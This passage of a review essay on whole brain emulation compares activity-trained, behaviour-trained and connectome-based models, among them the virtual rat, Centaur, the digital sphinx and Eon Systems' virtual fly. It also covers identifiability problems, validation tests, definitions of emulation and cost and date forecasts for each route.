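Judging a free-running model is harder than judging a forecast, because even an identical copy of the brain would soon drift away from the original. Mineault and colleagues borrow a distinction from meteorology, where nobody can predict the weather on a given day next year, but climate models can predict what kind of weather is likely. They would compare a model's predictions with the real animal moment by moment over short periods, and over long periods they would compare the "neural climate", the range of states the brain visits and how often it visits them.

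For behaviour, the best-known proposal is the embodied Turing test, from a 2023 paper by Zador and colleagues on what neuroscience could offer AI. A judge watches a real animal and a virtual one in the same simulated surroundings and tries to tell them apart. A virtual beaver would have to behave as beavers do, even in places where it hadn't been trained, but wouldn't have to reproduce what a particular beaver did. Mineault and colleagues think software could be trained to act as judge, which would make the test cheaper, though developers might then build virtual animals that satisfy the software's criteria without behaving more like real ones. They would add tests of learning, such as whether the virtual animal picks up a new task, forgets an old one or confuses the two.

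This is a high standard for a model of a species, but emulation requires a higher one, because a virtual beaver could pass without resembling any particular beaver.

### The virtual rat

The most advanced mammal model of this kind is a virtual rat. Merel and colleagues first showed that reinforcement learning could produce varied behaviour in a simulated rat body. Aldarondo and colleagues then built a more realistic version, described in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* (2024). They filmed real rats moving freely, reconstructed their movements in three dimensions, and trained an artificial network to make the simulated body reproduce them. At each moment, the network received the virtual body's current state and the posture the real rat was about to adopt, and computed the joint forces needed to reach that posture.

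The network never trained on neural data. Once it was trained, the researchers compared its internal activity with recordings from two areas of the real rats' brains that help control movement, the motor cortex and the sensorimotor striatum. The network's activity predicted the activity of the recorded neurons better than any measurement of the rats' movements did. Mineault and colleagues call the similarities striking.

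This is encouraging for embodied models. It suggests that having to control a realistic body limits what the controller can look like, so a model may learn from the body some of what neural recordings would teach it. But while the virtual rat can carry out a movement that a real rat made, the recording determines whether it grooms, rears or walks away. Its network also resembles a rat's motor system without copying it, since the match is statistical and covers two regions.

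### Models trained on behaviour alone

If a network can learn so much from behaviour in a body, researchers might not need neural recordings at all. Foresight's first "Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads" project and Mitelut's Foresight grant were both based on this idea. Rao lists a Turing test for cloned animals under Mitelut's grant. This test is closer to what emulation needs than Zador's version, because a clone has to resemble one particular animal.

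Mitelut's full plan adds brain recordings. The smallest version would follow one rodent for 30 days with 32 recording sites, producing about 83 billion readings. A model trained on a month of one animal's behaviour could learn the animal's habits, such as where it sleeps and how it explores. The model would learn much less about how the animal would react to something new, and without neural data it could produce the same habits in many different ways.

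The largest model of behaviour, Centaur, predicts people's choices. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, started with Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, including gambling games, memory tests and learning tasks, and trained the model to predict what the participants chose. The data contained more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained only a small set of additional weights. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside the training data better than the unmodified Llama did. In almost every experiment, it also beat the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. It also worked with reworded cover stories and some new kinds of task.

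Critics dispute that Centaur captures cognition and that it could stand in for human participants. When Liu and Ding replaced the task instructions with an order to choose option A, Centaur often still chose the right answer to the original question, which suggests that it was relying on patterns in the text instead of following the instructions. Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, whereas people usually manage about seven. Centaur seems to retain Llama's abilities despite its training on human data, and these can appear whenever a task differs from the experiments in the training set.

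Namazova and colleagues (2025) raise the objection most relevant to emulation in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. They accept that Centaur predicts well, but found that the behaviour it generates diverges systematically from human data. Both can be true because rollouts drift. When Centaur predicts a person's tenth choice, it can read that person's first nine, but when it acts as the participant, it can read only its own earlier choices.

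Binz and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection in their original paper. They ran Centaur on its own choices in a few tasks, including one where players choose between two slot machines. It won about as much as human players and explored uncertain options in a similar way. Both sides could be right, since a model may keep behaving like people in a short game with clear rewards but not elsewhere. Still, a few tasks are weak evidence that Centaur can simulate human participants in general.

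Centaur also isn't a model of any particular person. Its only information about an individual is that person's earlier choices in the prompt, and otherwise its predictions rely on patterns across the people in its training data.

None of these systems has yet been shown to run for hours or days in a body, without a script, and keep behaving like the particular animal it was trained on, as an emulation of a mammal would have to. To test this directly, researchers could record ten mice for several weeks, train a model on each, and run the models in a simulated arena. A classifier trained only on the real mice would then match each model to a mouse, where random guessing would be right one time in ten. A model might pass by copying something trivial, such as how fast its mouse runs, so the researchers would have to repeat the test in an arena new to both the mice and the models.

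## Why a model can predict well and still be wrong inside

A model could accurately predict a mouse's neural activity and still work quite differently from the mouse's brain, because many mechanisms can produce the same recording. A mechanism is identifiable if the data fit that mechanism and no other. When several mechanisms fit equally well, more data of the same kind won't help researchers choose between them.

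### Two circuits with the same recordings

*Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues) gives an example with two brain areas that works just as well with two neurons, A and B. On every trial, A and B either both fire or both stay silent.

In a one-way circuit, a signal from outside makes A fire on 75 per cent of trials, and A always makes B fire. B has no effect on A. In a two-way circuit, A and B each receive their own outside signal on 50 per cent of trials, independently of each other, and whichever neuron fires always makes the other fire too. Both stay silent only when neither signal arrives, which happens on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent of trials. Both therefore fire on the other 75 per cent, just as in the one-way circuit. In general, if A fires with probability *p*₀ in the one-way circuit, the two-way circuit matches it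 when each signal arrives with probability

*p*₁ = 1 − √(1 − *p*₀)

Someone who only recorded whether the neurons fired could not tell the two circuits apart, even with infinitely many trials. If the experimenter silences B, A will still fire on 75 per cent of trials in the one-way circuit, but on only 50 per cent in the two-way circuit, where it has lost B's input. A network trained on the recordings could have learned either circuit, and if it learned the wrong one, its predictions would still look perfect until someone silenced B.

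Precise timing might reveal the wiring, since A always fires before B in the one-way circuit. Sourmpis and colleagues therefore built two larger simulated circuits without this clue. Each had two areas of 250 spiking neurons, and in both circuits area A responded about 8 milliseconds before area B. Only one circuit had connections from B back to A.

They then trained two kinds of network on a thousand trials from each circuit. In the generic kind, any neuron could excite or inhibit any other. The constrained kind had spiking neurons and followed some basic biology. Each neuron's outgoing connections were either all excitatory or all inhibitory (Dale's law), inhibitory neurons connected only within their own area, and training discouraged connections between areas. The training data for both kinds included no trials in which an experimenter had interfered with the circuit.

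On ordinary trials, the generic network matched the one-way circuit's activity slightly better than the constrained network did, with an error of 0.16 compared with 0.19, where 0 is a perfect match. When the researchers artificially activated or silenced area B, the generic network's error jumped to 1.15, while the constrained network's rose only to 0.25. The generic network predicted that silencing B would make A respond on every trial. Silencing B actually had no effect on how often A responded in one simulated circuit and changed it by about 3 percentage points in the other.

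The same thing happened, less dramatically, with real mice. The mice had learned to lick a spout for water after a touch on a whisker. Sourmpis and colleagues modelled 1,500 neurons from six areas of the cortex, using recordings from 18 mice, and predicted how often the mice would lick when an experimenter silenced one area. The generic network again matched the ordinary trials better, so anyone judging by that fit would have chosen it, but its predictions for the silenced trials were off by 21 percentage points on average, against 16 for the constrained network.

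An error of 16 points is still large, and the test wasn't completely blind, because the researchers chose the simulated light strength that best reproduced the mice's licking. Most of the improvement came from Dale's law and local inhibition. The light in these experiments acts on particular types of cell, so it helps to model their basic behaviour correctly. Sourmpis and colleagues don't rule out that a generic network trained on far more data would do as well.

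### Inferring connections from activity

Recording more neurons would help, because unrecorded neurons often cause misleading correlations, but it would not solve the problem. In *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly coupled recurrent circuits* (published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2020 under a slightly different title), Das and Fiete studied algorithms that estimate a circuit's connections from its activity. They found that even sophisticated algorithms, given large amounts of data from every neuron, tend to infer connections that don't exist.

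Suppose neuron A excites neuron B, and B excites neuron C. The activity of A and C will be correlated although nothing connects them directly. A good algorithm attributes the whole correlation to B and leaves out a link from A to C, which statisticians call "explaining away". But this depends on the algorithm having the right equations. If its equations make B's effect on C proportional to B's activity when the real effect levels off, B's activity won't quite account for C's, and the algorithm may add a link from A to C to make up the difference.

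Das and Fiete found that these errors are worst when neurons are strongly correlated, as they are in circuits with a lot of feedback. The equations will inevitably differ from the brain in some ways, and Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020) reports that no amount of data removes the bias. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning and functional coupling* reports that slowly varying influences from outside the recorded population also distort the estimates, and more so when the neurons interact strongly.

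An activity-trained model can also use A as a shortcut for predicting C, even though it doesn't have to list any connections. The shortcut doesn't reduce accuracy while B works normally, but it gives the wrong answer if B stops.

As a remedy, Das and Fiete propose disturbing the circuit, for example with strong noise or a signal that briefly suppresses it, and recording activity far from its usual balance. They found this promising in simulations. *Inferring circuit mechanisms from sparse neural recording and global perturbation in grid cells* describes simulations of the cells that help an animal keep track of its position. In these simulations, disturbing the whole circuit and recording a handful of cells was enough to tell one-way mechanisms from mechanisms with feedback. A small amount of data from disturbing a circuit can therefore be more useful for identifying its mechanism than a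 large amount from observation alone.

Simulated networks trained on the same task can differ internally. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, such as tracking position from movement. Harder tasks made the networks' activity more alike but their connection strengths less alike. This is mildly encouraging for copying a brain's activity, but discouraging for inferring its wiring from the trained model.

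*Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation in Heterogeneous Dentate Gyrus Networks* compared 47 simulated versions of a part of the hippocampus that helps keep similar experiences distinct. Four had similar activity and did this about equally well, but their synapses were very different. In one, an entire class of neurons, the mossy cells, never fired.

Real brains may also reach the same result in different ways, in which case a copy wouldn't need every synapse to match. But a drug that acted on mossy cells would affect networks that use them and have no effect on a network that doesn't. So whether two networks count as equivalent depends on what might happen to them later.

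### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Matching an animal's behaviour is even weaker evidence that a model is right inside than matching its neural activity. The clearest demonstration comes from the laboratories of Bingni Brunton and John Tuthill at the University of Washington, which attached a worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly. According to one reviewer, the work was a response to the company Eon Systems, which had announced that it had "uploaded" a fly but had not published a paper or code.

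Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, built a model of the *C. elegans* nervous system from its connectome. They gave each of the 302 neurons a simple rule for responding to input, set the strength of each connection by counting synapses, and made it excitatory or inhibitory according to the chemical the sending neuron releases. They never trained this part. They then took a physics simulation of a fly's body, with 42 actuators driving six legs and 148 sensors measuring the angles of its joints and body. They fed the sensor signals into the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections, so no neuron received the input it would receive in a worm.

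The only part that learned was an artificial network between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs. Reinforcement learning rewarded this network for moving the legs as real flies did in recordings. The resulting model, called the digital sphinx, walks very realistically, with natural joint angles and leg coordination. Its worm neurons show rhythmic activity, but only because the stepping legs send them rhythmic signals.

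Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons to control its legs than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues conclude that the model is biologically meaningless and is not an emulation. They suspect that a randomly connected network would have done as well as the worm's brain, since all the learning took place elsewhere.

Brunton and colleagues didn't test that suspicion, and reviewers at *eLife*, which published the preprint, asked them to. One proposed replacing the connectome with a random network, shuffling its connections, or using some other simple system. Another pointed out that worms wriggle rhythmically, so the worm's wiring may supply a real rhythm that the trained network converts into steps. If so, the sphinx might fail at something less rhythmic, such as finding its way by sight. The same reviewer asked how the team could have told that the model was useless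 if they had used a fly's brain and connected the senses correctly.

The sphinx is good evidence that realistic walking doesn't validate the brain model behind it. It is weaker evidence against activity-trained models, which must reproduce neural activity as well as movement, and against the virtual rat, which was checked against recordings from real rats. But both kinds of model use flexible trained networks, and one reviewer argued that the warning should apply to all such networks, however they were trained.

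### Where wiring alone goes wrong

If prediction is a poor guide to mechanism, the obvious alternative is to measure the mechanism directly, as the structural route would. The worm is the best animal for testing this, because researchers know its wiring and can stimulate its neurons individually.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, engineered worms so that a focused beam of light could activate a single neuron. They activated one neuron every 30 seconds and filmed the others. Using 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the worm's head. In 1,310 of them (6 per cent), activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. These pairs didn't need a direct connection, because signals could take any route through the network.

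They compared this map with a simulation built from the connectome, in which they activated the same neurons. Pairs that the simulation predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more, but it predicted the size of the responses poorly. Its *R*², which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a model no better than one that always predicts the average response, was below 0. Many pairs with a direct synapse showed no measurable effect, and some pairs for which the simulation predicted almost nothing responded strongly.

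Part of the reason is that a wiring diagram doesn't show how strong a connection is, and doesn't always show whether it is excitatory or inhibitory. When Randi and colleagues chose the strengths and signs (excitatory or inhibitory) that best fitted their measurements, without adding any connections, agreement improved but remained poor. Some signals therefore seem to travel outside the wiring. Signalling in mutant worms that can't properly release peptides and certain other chemicals into the surrounding fluid matched the connectome somewhat better, as expected if those chemicals carry some of the signals. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* gives a draft map of this "wireless" signalling, based on which neurons produce each peptide and which have receptors for it.

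The measured map also predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than models based on anatomy. This supports the recording-driven camp's doubts about connectomes, but it doesn't show that passive recording is enough, because Randi and colleagues had to stimulate the neurons to get the map. They also held the worms still, and the engineered worms were less active than normal ones. For many pairs of neurons, the response varied between trials and animals, sometimes switching between excitation and inhibition. Randi and colleagues attribute this to the worm's state and history and to differences between individuals, so an average over 113 worms can't describe any one of them exactly.

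### Combining wiring with training

A connectome leaves out a lot, but it greatly reduces what a network has to learn. A circuit of 1,000 neurons has a million possible connections, and a generic network must learn a strength for each one. If the wiring and its strengths are known, and each neuron has two unknown properties, such as baseline activity and sensitivity to input, the network has to learn only 2,000 numbers.

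In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied how much recording is needed to determine what a connectome leaves unknown. They simulated a "teacher" network to stand in for a brain and a "student" network with the same wiring but without the teacher's individual neuron properties. They trained the student to match the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then tested whether it could predict the activity of the others. Two of the teachers used real fly connectomes, one from the circuit that controls a larva's movement and one from the circuit that tracks which way an adult fly is facing.

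The wiring alone was often not enough, because networks with identical connections could behave very differently. Given the wiring and recordings from a small number of neurons, the student network predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons well above chance, but it failed without the wiring. The number of recorded neurons it needed depended on how many dimensions the activity had, not on how many neurons there were. Researchers can also use the theory to identify which neurons are most worth recording.

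This is the best argument for a hybrid of the two routes, because it would allow researchers to leave most of a brain unrecorded. A hybrid should work best where activity is simple, as in the fly's compass, which only has to represent an angle. The mouse cortex is a harder case, since the number of dimensions in its activity was still growing at a million neurons. The student also had the advantage of following the same equations as its teacher, which no model of a real brain will do. The errors Das and Fiete describe arise when the equations differ.

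A model can sometimes be trained without neural recordings. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a network from the measured wiring of 64 cell types in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They didn't know the properties of the individual cells and synapses, so they set them by training the network to detect motion in films. The trained network's predictions agreed with measurements of neural activity from 26 earlier studies.

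The network could have detected motion in many ways, but the fly's wiring ruled out most of them. Lappalainen and colleagues found that constraining a network with wiring is more likely to work when each neuron connects to only a few others, as is normal in brains. This is presumably because a sparse network has fewer ways to produce the same result.

They also had to know what the circuit was for. "Detect motion" is a good description of the early visual system's job, but nobody could describe a whole brain's job precisely enough to train a network on it. Researchers could use neural recordings instead. The wiring would limit the possible mechanisms, and the recordings would help researchers choose among them. They should eventually be able to try this on a vertebrate with the ZAPBench zebrafish, which has a whole-brain recording but an unfinished connectome.

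*Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities* describes networks whose starting weights came from the MICrONS wiring data from mice. They performed better than unconstrained networks on decision-making tasks. This is a useful engineering result, but it isn't evidence that the networks do the tasks the way a mouse does.

A hybrid gives up the recording-driven route's main advantage, which was not needing a connectome. Some of the benefit may be possible without one, though. Sourmpis and colleagues, who had no connectome, inferred whether a neuron was excitatory or inhibitory from the shape of its spikes, and used the general rule that inhibitory neurons in the cortex rarely reach other areas. Even this crude information improved the predictions.

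### States that nobody recorded

An unfamiliar natural situation can reveal a model's internal errors, just as an artificial event like silencing a neuron can. Those errors can therefore matter even if a copy only needs to be right about natural events.

Suppose neurons A and B always fired together during a recording, and a third neuron, C, matched them. A model might predict C from a weighted sum:

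C = *a*A + *b*B

Any weights from A and B to C that add up to 1 fit the recording perfectly, such as 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 3 and −2. Now suppose something happens that the recording didn't include, perhaps a fright, and A is active at a level of 1 while B is silent. Models with these three pairs of weights predict that C's activity will be 1, 0.5 and 3 respectively. The recording can't show which prediction is correct, so what a model predicts depends on how it was trained. Training that starts from weights near zero will usually settle on 0.5 and 0.5, whatever the weights in the brain are.

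A large network has millions of internal details that the recording doesn't determine. Each one affects the network's behaviour only in states that the recording didn't cover, and laboratory recordings include very little starvation, illness, fighting or escape. An ordinary network's output doesn't show when it has entered a state unlike those in its training data.

One response is to train many models on the same data and see where they disagree. *Identifying Connectivity Distributions from Neural Dynamics Using Flows* applies a related idea to circuits. The method finds a range of possible connections that fit the recordings, rather than a single set, to separate the features that the computation requires from those that the data merely fail to rule out. Researchers have tried it on recordings from the frontal cortex of rats making decisions. This approach would at least show which parts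 of a model the existing data don't determine, but only new data can settle them.

Even if Mitelut is right that causes don't matter in themselves, his emulator would need either the right causes or recordings of every circumstance, and an animal's life contains too many circumstances to record.

Not every network fails in unfamiliar conditions, as the tests of Pangu-Weather showed, but a brain lacks the uniform physics that helped that model.

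### Learning

A brain also changes its own wiring, so even a perfect model of how it works today will become less accurate. These changes are hard to detect in a short recording. For illustration, suppose a synapse strengthens by 5 per cent, and the response it produces varies by 50 per cent from one occasion to the next. To detect the change reliably, an experimenter would have to average about 1,600 responses from before it and 1,600 from after, but a two-hour session with one response every ten seconds contains only 720 in total. A model with fixed connections can therefore score well on a short recording, because leaving out learning barely affects its predictions.

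Longer recordings would reveal that connections change but might not show the rule behind the changes. For example, a synapse might strengthen whenever the neurons on both sides of it fire together, or only if a reward follows. If the animal received a reward every time the neurons fired together, both rules would predict the same recording. A copy with the wrong rule would behave normally at first, then pick up habits that the animal never would.

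Randi and colleagues describe plasticity and neuromodulators as ways of selecting among the possible circuits within the same wiring. In flies, for instance, plasticity alters the connections of the compass circuit. A recording made in one state shows one of the possible circuits, and a connectome doesn't show which ones are active.

Supporters of activity-trained models can answer that a network with fixed weights can still adapt by carrying information forward in its internal activity, as language models do when they pick up a new task from examples in the prompt. A brain model trained on recordings of animals learning many different things might learn to imitate learning. But nobody has such recordings at the necessary scale, and current forecasting models usually receive only between half a second and four minutes of past activity. Anything a model learned this way would also be lost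 once it passed out of the network's memory.

### Telling a copy from a mimic

The weaknesses described above suggest four kinds of test, all of which are feasible in at least some animals.

Researchers can test whether a model has the right causes by having it predict the effects of perturbations left out of its training. In the worm, they could train a model on ordinary recordings and on the effects of stimulating most of the head's neurons, then test its predictions for the rest. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a simpler version, in which researchers stimulated simulated neurons one at a time and compared the results with Randi's map. Because real worms respond inconsistently, a fair target would be to predict a worm's responses as well as earlier measurements from the same worm do. The test would also need the controls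 that the sphinx's reviewers asked for. If a model with shuffled connections does equally well, the wiring isn't improving the predictions.

New situations test whether the model works outside its training data. ZAPBench already holds back one visual stimulus, but a harder test would hold back a whole kind of experience. Researchers could train a model on neural activity from a mouse that had never met a cat or gone hungry, then compare the model's prediction with how the mouse reacts when it first meets a cat or goes hungry. They would have to record the prediction beforehand, because the first experience can't be repeated.

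Long rollouts test whether the model stays within the range of states the animal visits. The most informative rollouts would include a disturbance partway through, since a model can look stable by settling into an average state and staying there. After a brief fright, for example, a mouse's neural activity and behaviour take time to return to normal. The model should recover at about the same speed and through similar states.

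Matching an animal's learning curve is the hardest test for a model to pass by imitation. The researchers would freeze a copy of the model, teach the animal a new task, and then give the model the same lessons. They would compare the whole course of learning, including how many attempts each needed, which mistakes each made, and how quickly the habit faded once the rewards stopped. A final score would be much less informative, because a network can reach the same skill by a completely different path.

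Passing all four tests would not prove that a model is identical to the animal, because there are always more perturbations to try. But far fewer mechanisms would fit the data, and the remaining differences might not matter for most purposes. So far, researchers have run only parts of this programme, mostly in worms, fish and mice.

A model of a person would be much harder to test than a model of an animal. Researchers can't currently use light to control neurons throughout a human brain, and surgeons stimulate only a few sites for a short time. It would be unethical to expose someone to severe hunger or fear to check a model. A model of a person would therefore rest largely on the assumption that methods that worked in animals also work in humans. The states hardest to test would include many in which a person's character matters most.

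## Whether the approach brings emulation forward or redefines it

Researchers use the word "emulation" for several different achievements, so they might disagree about whether to call a model an emulation even if it passed every test they could run on a mouse. Recordings of neural activity could help them reach one of these achievements sooner without helping them reach the others.

### What counts as success

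Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report lists nine levels of success. The lowest three are preparation: an inventory of the brain's parts at a particular scale (level 1a), a complete three-dimensional scan (1b), and a database that combines them (2). At level 3, a model built from the database produces basic activity typical of the species, such as sleep and waking. A level 4 model shows the species' full range of behaviour and can learn as the species does. At level 5, the model's activity resembles one particular brain more than any other, and it keeps most of that brain's memories and skills, so someone who knew the animal would recognise it. At level 6, the model can fill a human social role (6a), has the same kind of conscious experience as the original (6b), or is the same person continuing to exist (6c). Sandberg and Bostrom mostly leave level 6 aside as poorly understood and hard to test.

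Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that a complete inventory and scan at some scale of detail would make the higher levels achievable. The recording-driven route skips both. Levels 4, 5 and 6a describe what a model does, so a model built this way could meet them as worded. It could still fail Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation, which requires the model's internal state to change by the same rule as the brain's.

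"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" ranks models by detail, from abstract modules of thought at level 1 to quantum physics at level 11. Models of the averaged activity of neurons or groups of neurons are at level 3, and networks of spiking neurons are at level 4. John Fiala, a participant in the 2007 workshop, thought that capturing what is specific to an individual brain would probably take at least level 4. Others thought it would take level 5, which adds ion channels and electric currents. Most activity-trained models learn from calcium signals or from spikes counted in short bins, which puts them at about level 3, and models of fMRI scans are nearer level 2. The participants' estimates were guesses, so they don't rule the approach out, but most of today's models are below the level the participants thought necessary for copying an individual.

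In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues kept the distinction between simulation and emulation. In their definition, an emulation matches a brain's outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". They treat how accurately it does so as a separate question, called faithfulness.

The word "chosen" allows even a coarse level of description. Suppose researchers describe a brain by the average activity of 200 regions and train a model that correctly predicts how stimulating or silencing any region affects all the others. The model would match the brain's causal relationships at that level, even though it contained no neurons.

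Zanichelli and colleagues reduce this freedom by setting minimum requirements on seven scales: accuracy of connections, share of the brain's neurons included, variety of cell types, plasticity, detail of each neuron, chemical modulation and time resolution. An activity-trained network usually has artificial connections, generic units, fixed weights and no chemical modulation, so it is at or near the "pure simulation" end of most scales.

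Schons sets a stricter standard for components, arguing that any viable emulation needs a wiring diagram, certain non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and plasticity. By this standard, an activity-trained model can't qualify without a wiring diagram, however good its predictions are. No existing model of any kind has all of these components.

Mitelut doesn't require a model to have any particular parts, only that its behaviour and cognitive states, including consciousness, be indistinguishable from the animal's. He expects the first emulators to benefit from recordings of selected areas, such as the frontal and sensory regions, until someone can record the whole brain. A model trained on those recordings would fall well short of the 90 per cent of neurons that Zanichelli and colleagues require for a "whole brain" model.

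Others choose a looser standard to avoid philosophical disputes. In *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, the interviewer used "whole brain emulation" to mean level 6a, which sets aside consciousness and personal identity. But an AI system built without brain data might be able to fill some human roles, so reaching level 6a doesn't by itself show that anyone has copied a brain.

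The table below compares activity-trained models with each standard.

| Standard | What it requires | Today's activity-trained models | With more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 levels 1a, 1b and 2 | Parts list, scan and database | Not met | Cannot meet by design |
| 2008 level 3 | A model of the mapped parts that produces typical brain activity | Not met | Cannot meet as worded, but could produce similar activity |
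| 2008 level 4 | The species' full behaviour and capacity to learn | Not met | Possible if the model can also learn |
| 2008 level 5 | One animal's activity, memories and skills | Not met | Possible for habits; doubtful for memories that never affected the recording |
| 2008 level 6a | Fills a human social role | Not met | Possible, but weak evidence of a copy |
| 2008 levels 6b and 6c | The same kind of experience; the same person | No agreed test | Depends on one's philosophy |
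| Zanichelli and colleagues | The same internal causes at a chosen level of detail | Not met | Possible at the recorded level with perturbation data; their minimum scales are a further obstacle |
| Schons | Wiring, other cells and hormones, activity, plasticity | Not met | Cannot meet without a connectome |
| Mitelut | Indistinguishable behaviour and experience | Not met | Possible in his view, though nobody can check the experience |

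More data could help a model meet behavioural standards, but not standards that require a map of the brain. Supporters of training on recordings can reasonably reply that the map was only ever a means to an end. They would then need to show that their models meet the behavioural standards for the right reasons, including in situations that nobody recorded.

### What the 2024 workshop expected

Participants at Foresight's May 2024 workshop in Berkeley estimated costs and dates for each route. The figures below come from Rao, and the dates in the last column assume that work began that month.

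| Route and target | Cost | Time | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording-driven, mouse | $20 million or more | 4 years | 2028 |
| Recording-driven, macaque | $100 million | 5–6 years | 2029–2030 |
| Recording-driven, human | $1–2 billion | 7 years | 2031 |
| Structural, human | $2–4 billion | About 10 years | 2034 |

Rao describes all of these as ballpark estimates for comparison only, and the participants did not agree on all the details. Other figures in the same report don't match them. The recording-driven working group estimated $5–10 million for a mouse study and $2.5–10 million over two to four years for a proof of principle in a non-mammal, but allowed up to 20 years for a comprehensive human model. That would move the human date from 2031 to as late as 2044.

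The structural estimate is also ambiguous. The workshop's comparison table lists about ten years to develop the scanning and modelling methods and about five to build the first emulation. If the five years come after the ten, the estimated date is 2039 instead of 2034.

If the estimates are right, the recording-driven route would cost about half as much for a human and take about three years less, a much smaller advantage than talk of a cheap shortcut suggests. The savings are larger in animals, but there too the comparison depends on the goal. The structural group estimated that a mouse connectome would cost $30–400 million and take two to five years, a range that includes the four years estimated for a recording-driven mouse. A connectome isn't yet a working model, but Rao doesn't define what the recording-driven mouse would have to do either.

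The recording-driven group's measures of success were behavioural metrics, causal interventions, and a plan relating the scale of recordings to model quality. These are sensible research goals, but they don't require reproducing a particular mouse. For the later stages, the comparison table describes modelling behaviour and neural activity around a "central goal of safe behavior". A model built for that purpose might be useful without copying any individual.

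By October 2026, about 29 of the 48 months allowed for the mouse had passed. The best activity-trained mouse models still covered only visual responses or very short forecasts, and none was a model of a whole mouse that could run on its own.

Little time remains even for collecting data. Mitelut's plan to record fifteen rodents for two years would have had to start by May 2026 to finish by the deadline, and that would have left no time for training or tests. The deadline was also conditional on funding, so missing it would not by itself show that the method fails. A mouse-like model that reproduces only a few laboratory behaviours is still plausible by 2028, but a level 5 mouse by then is very unlikely because no existing method can record most of a mouse's brain while the animal moves freely.

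The date for human emulation is harder to defend. Current methods reach so few of a person's neurons that a seven-year human project would have to rely mainly on electrodes in a few places, blood-flow scans and behaviour. With a billion dollars, researchers could record many more people and improve the implants, but they couldn't remove the physical limits on recording. The result would probably be a general model of human responses with some personal detail.

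### Forecasts for the structural route

Schons is much less optimistic than the workshop about the structural route. He thinks researchers could build an accurate, well-validated emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish, in three to eight years. If that works, he expects the first convincing mouse model in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and the first human model by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

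He describes these as optimistic figures with very wide error bars. The costs could easily be ten times higher, the mouse could take ten more years, and the human could take another 20 to 50, which would delay a human emulation from the late 2040s to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. He also extrapolates that a first human connectome would cost about $100 billion at current prices for microscopes, storage and computing. That is more than the tens of billions he forecasts for the whole project, so his forecast seems to depend on large further price cuts.

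The gap between Schons's forecast and the workshop's is a rough measure of the workshop's optimism. Counting from 2024, the workshop allowed about 10 years for a structural human emulation, while Schons allows 24 if we take 2048 as his date. Multiplying the seven years estimated for a recording-driven human model by the same factor gives about 17 years, or 2041. There is no reason to expect proportionally equal delays on the two routes, but 2041 is close to the working group's upper estimate of 2044. On these figures, a comprehensive recording-driven model would arrive only a few years before Schons's structural one, well within his margin of error.

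Schons also expects the first structural emulations to be generic, because researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many animals to cover everything. The result won't have one individual's memories and personality, so his forecast is closer to level 4 than level 5. The first structural models may therefore describe an average animal, which weakens the common objection that activity-trained models do so. However, a complete scan of one brain should record at least some traces of that individual's memories in its wiring, even if researchers can't yet interpret them.

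### The fly from a wiring diagram

The best evidence for the structural route comes from flies, beginning with the 2024 model by Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley. In *Towards Embodied, Whole Brain Emulations*, Shiu described the model's predictions of neural activity as "reasonably accurate" and said he and others had since given it a body.

In early March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, posted a video of a virtual fly that it presented as a brain emulation controlling a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* gives the company's figures as more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, connected to a body in the physics simulator MuJoCo. That is about 90 per cent of the fly's neurons, right at the threshold Zanichelli and colleagues set for a whole-brain model. Carboncopies reports that Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg,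 seemingly confirmed on X that the company had uploaded a fly, and that the claim attracted millions of views.

Eon Systems was more modest in its explanation of the work, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The company called the fly "very much a work-in-progress" and a first step, and credited the adult fly connectome and existing models constrained by it, which other groups had produced.

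Neuroscientists objected that Eon had combined existing models of the fly's brain and body without showing that the brain model controlled the body. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, they asked how the brain model could drive the body when there seemed to be no spinal cord. A fly's equivalent is the ventral nerve cord, which contains the motor neurons for its legs. If it is missing, other software has to turn the brain's output into steps, and that software may generate much of the movement. Some critics accused the company of misleading conduct. Carboncopies argued that such announcements bypass scientific scrutiny and called for careful definitions, success criteria and validation metrics.

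A later model could include both the brain and the nerve cord, since Zanichelli and colleagues list a 2025 reconstruction of both in their entirety from a male fly. It would still need the controls that the digital sphinx's reviewers asked for, such as shuffled wiring, because realistic movement alone is weak evidence that the brain model is right.

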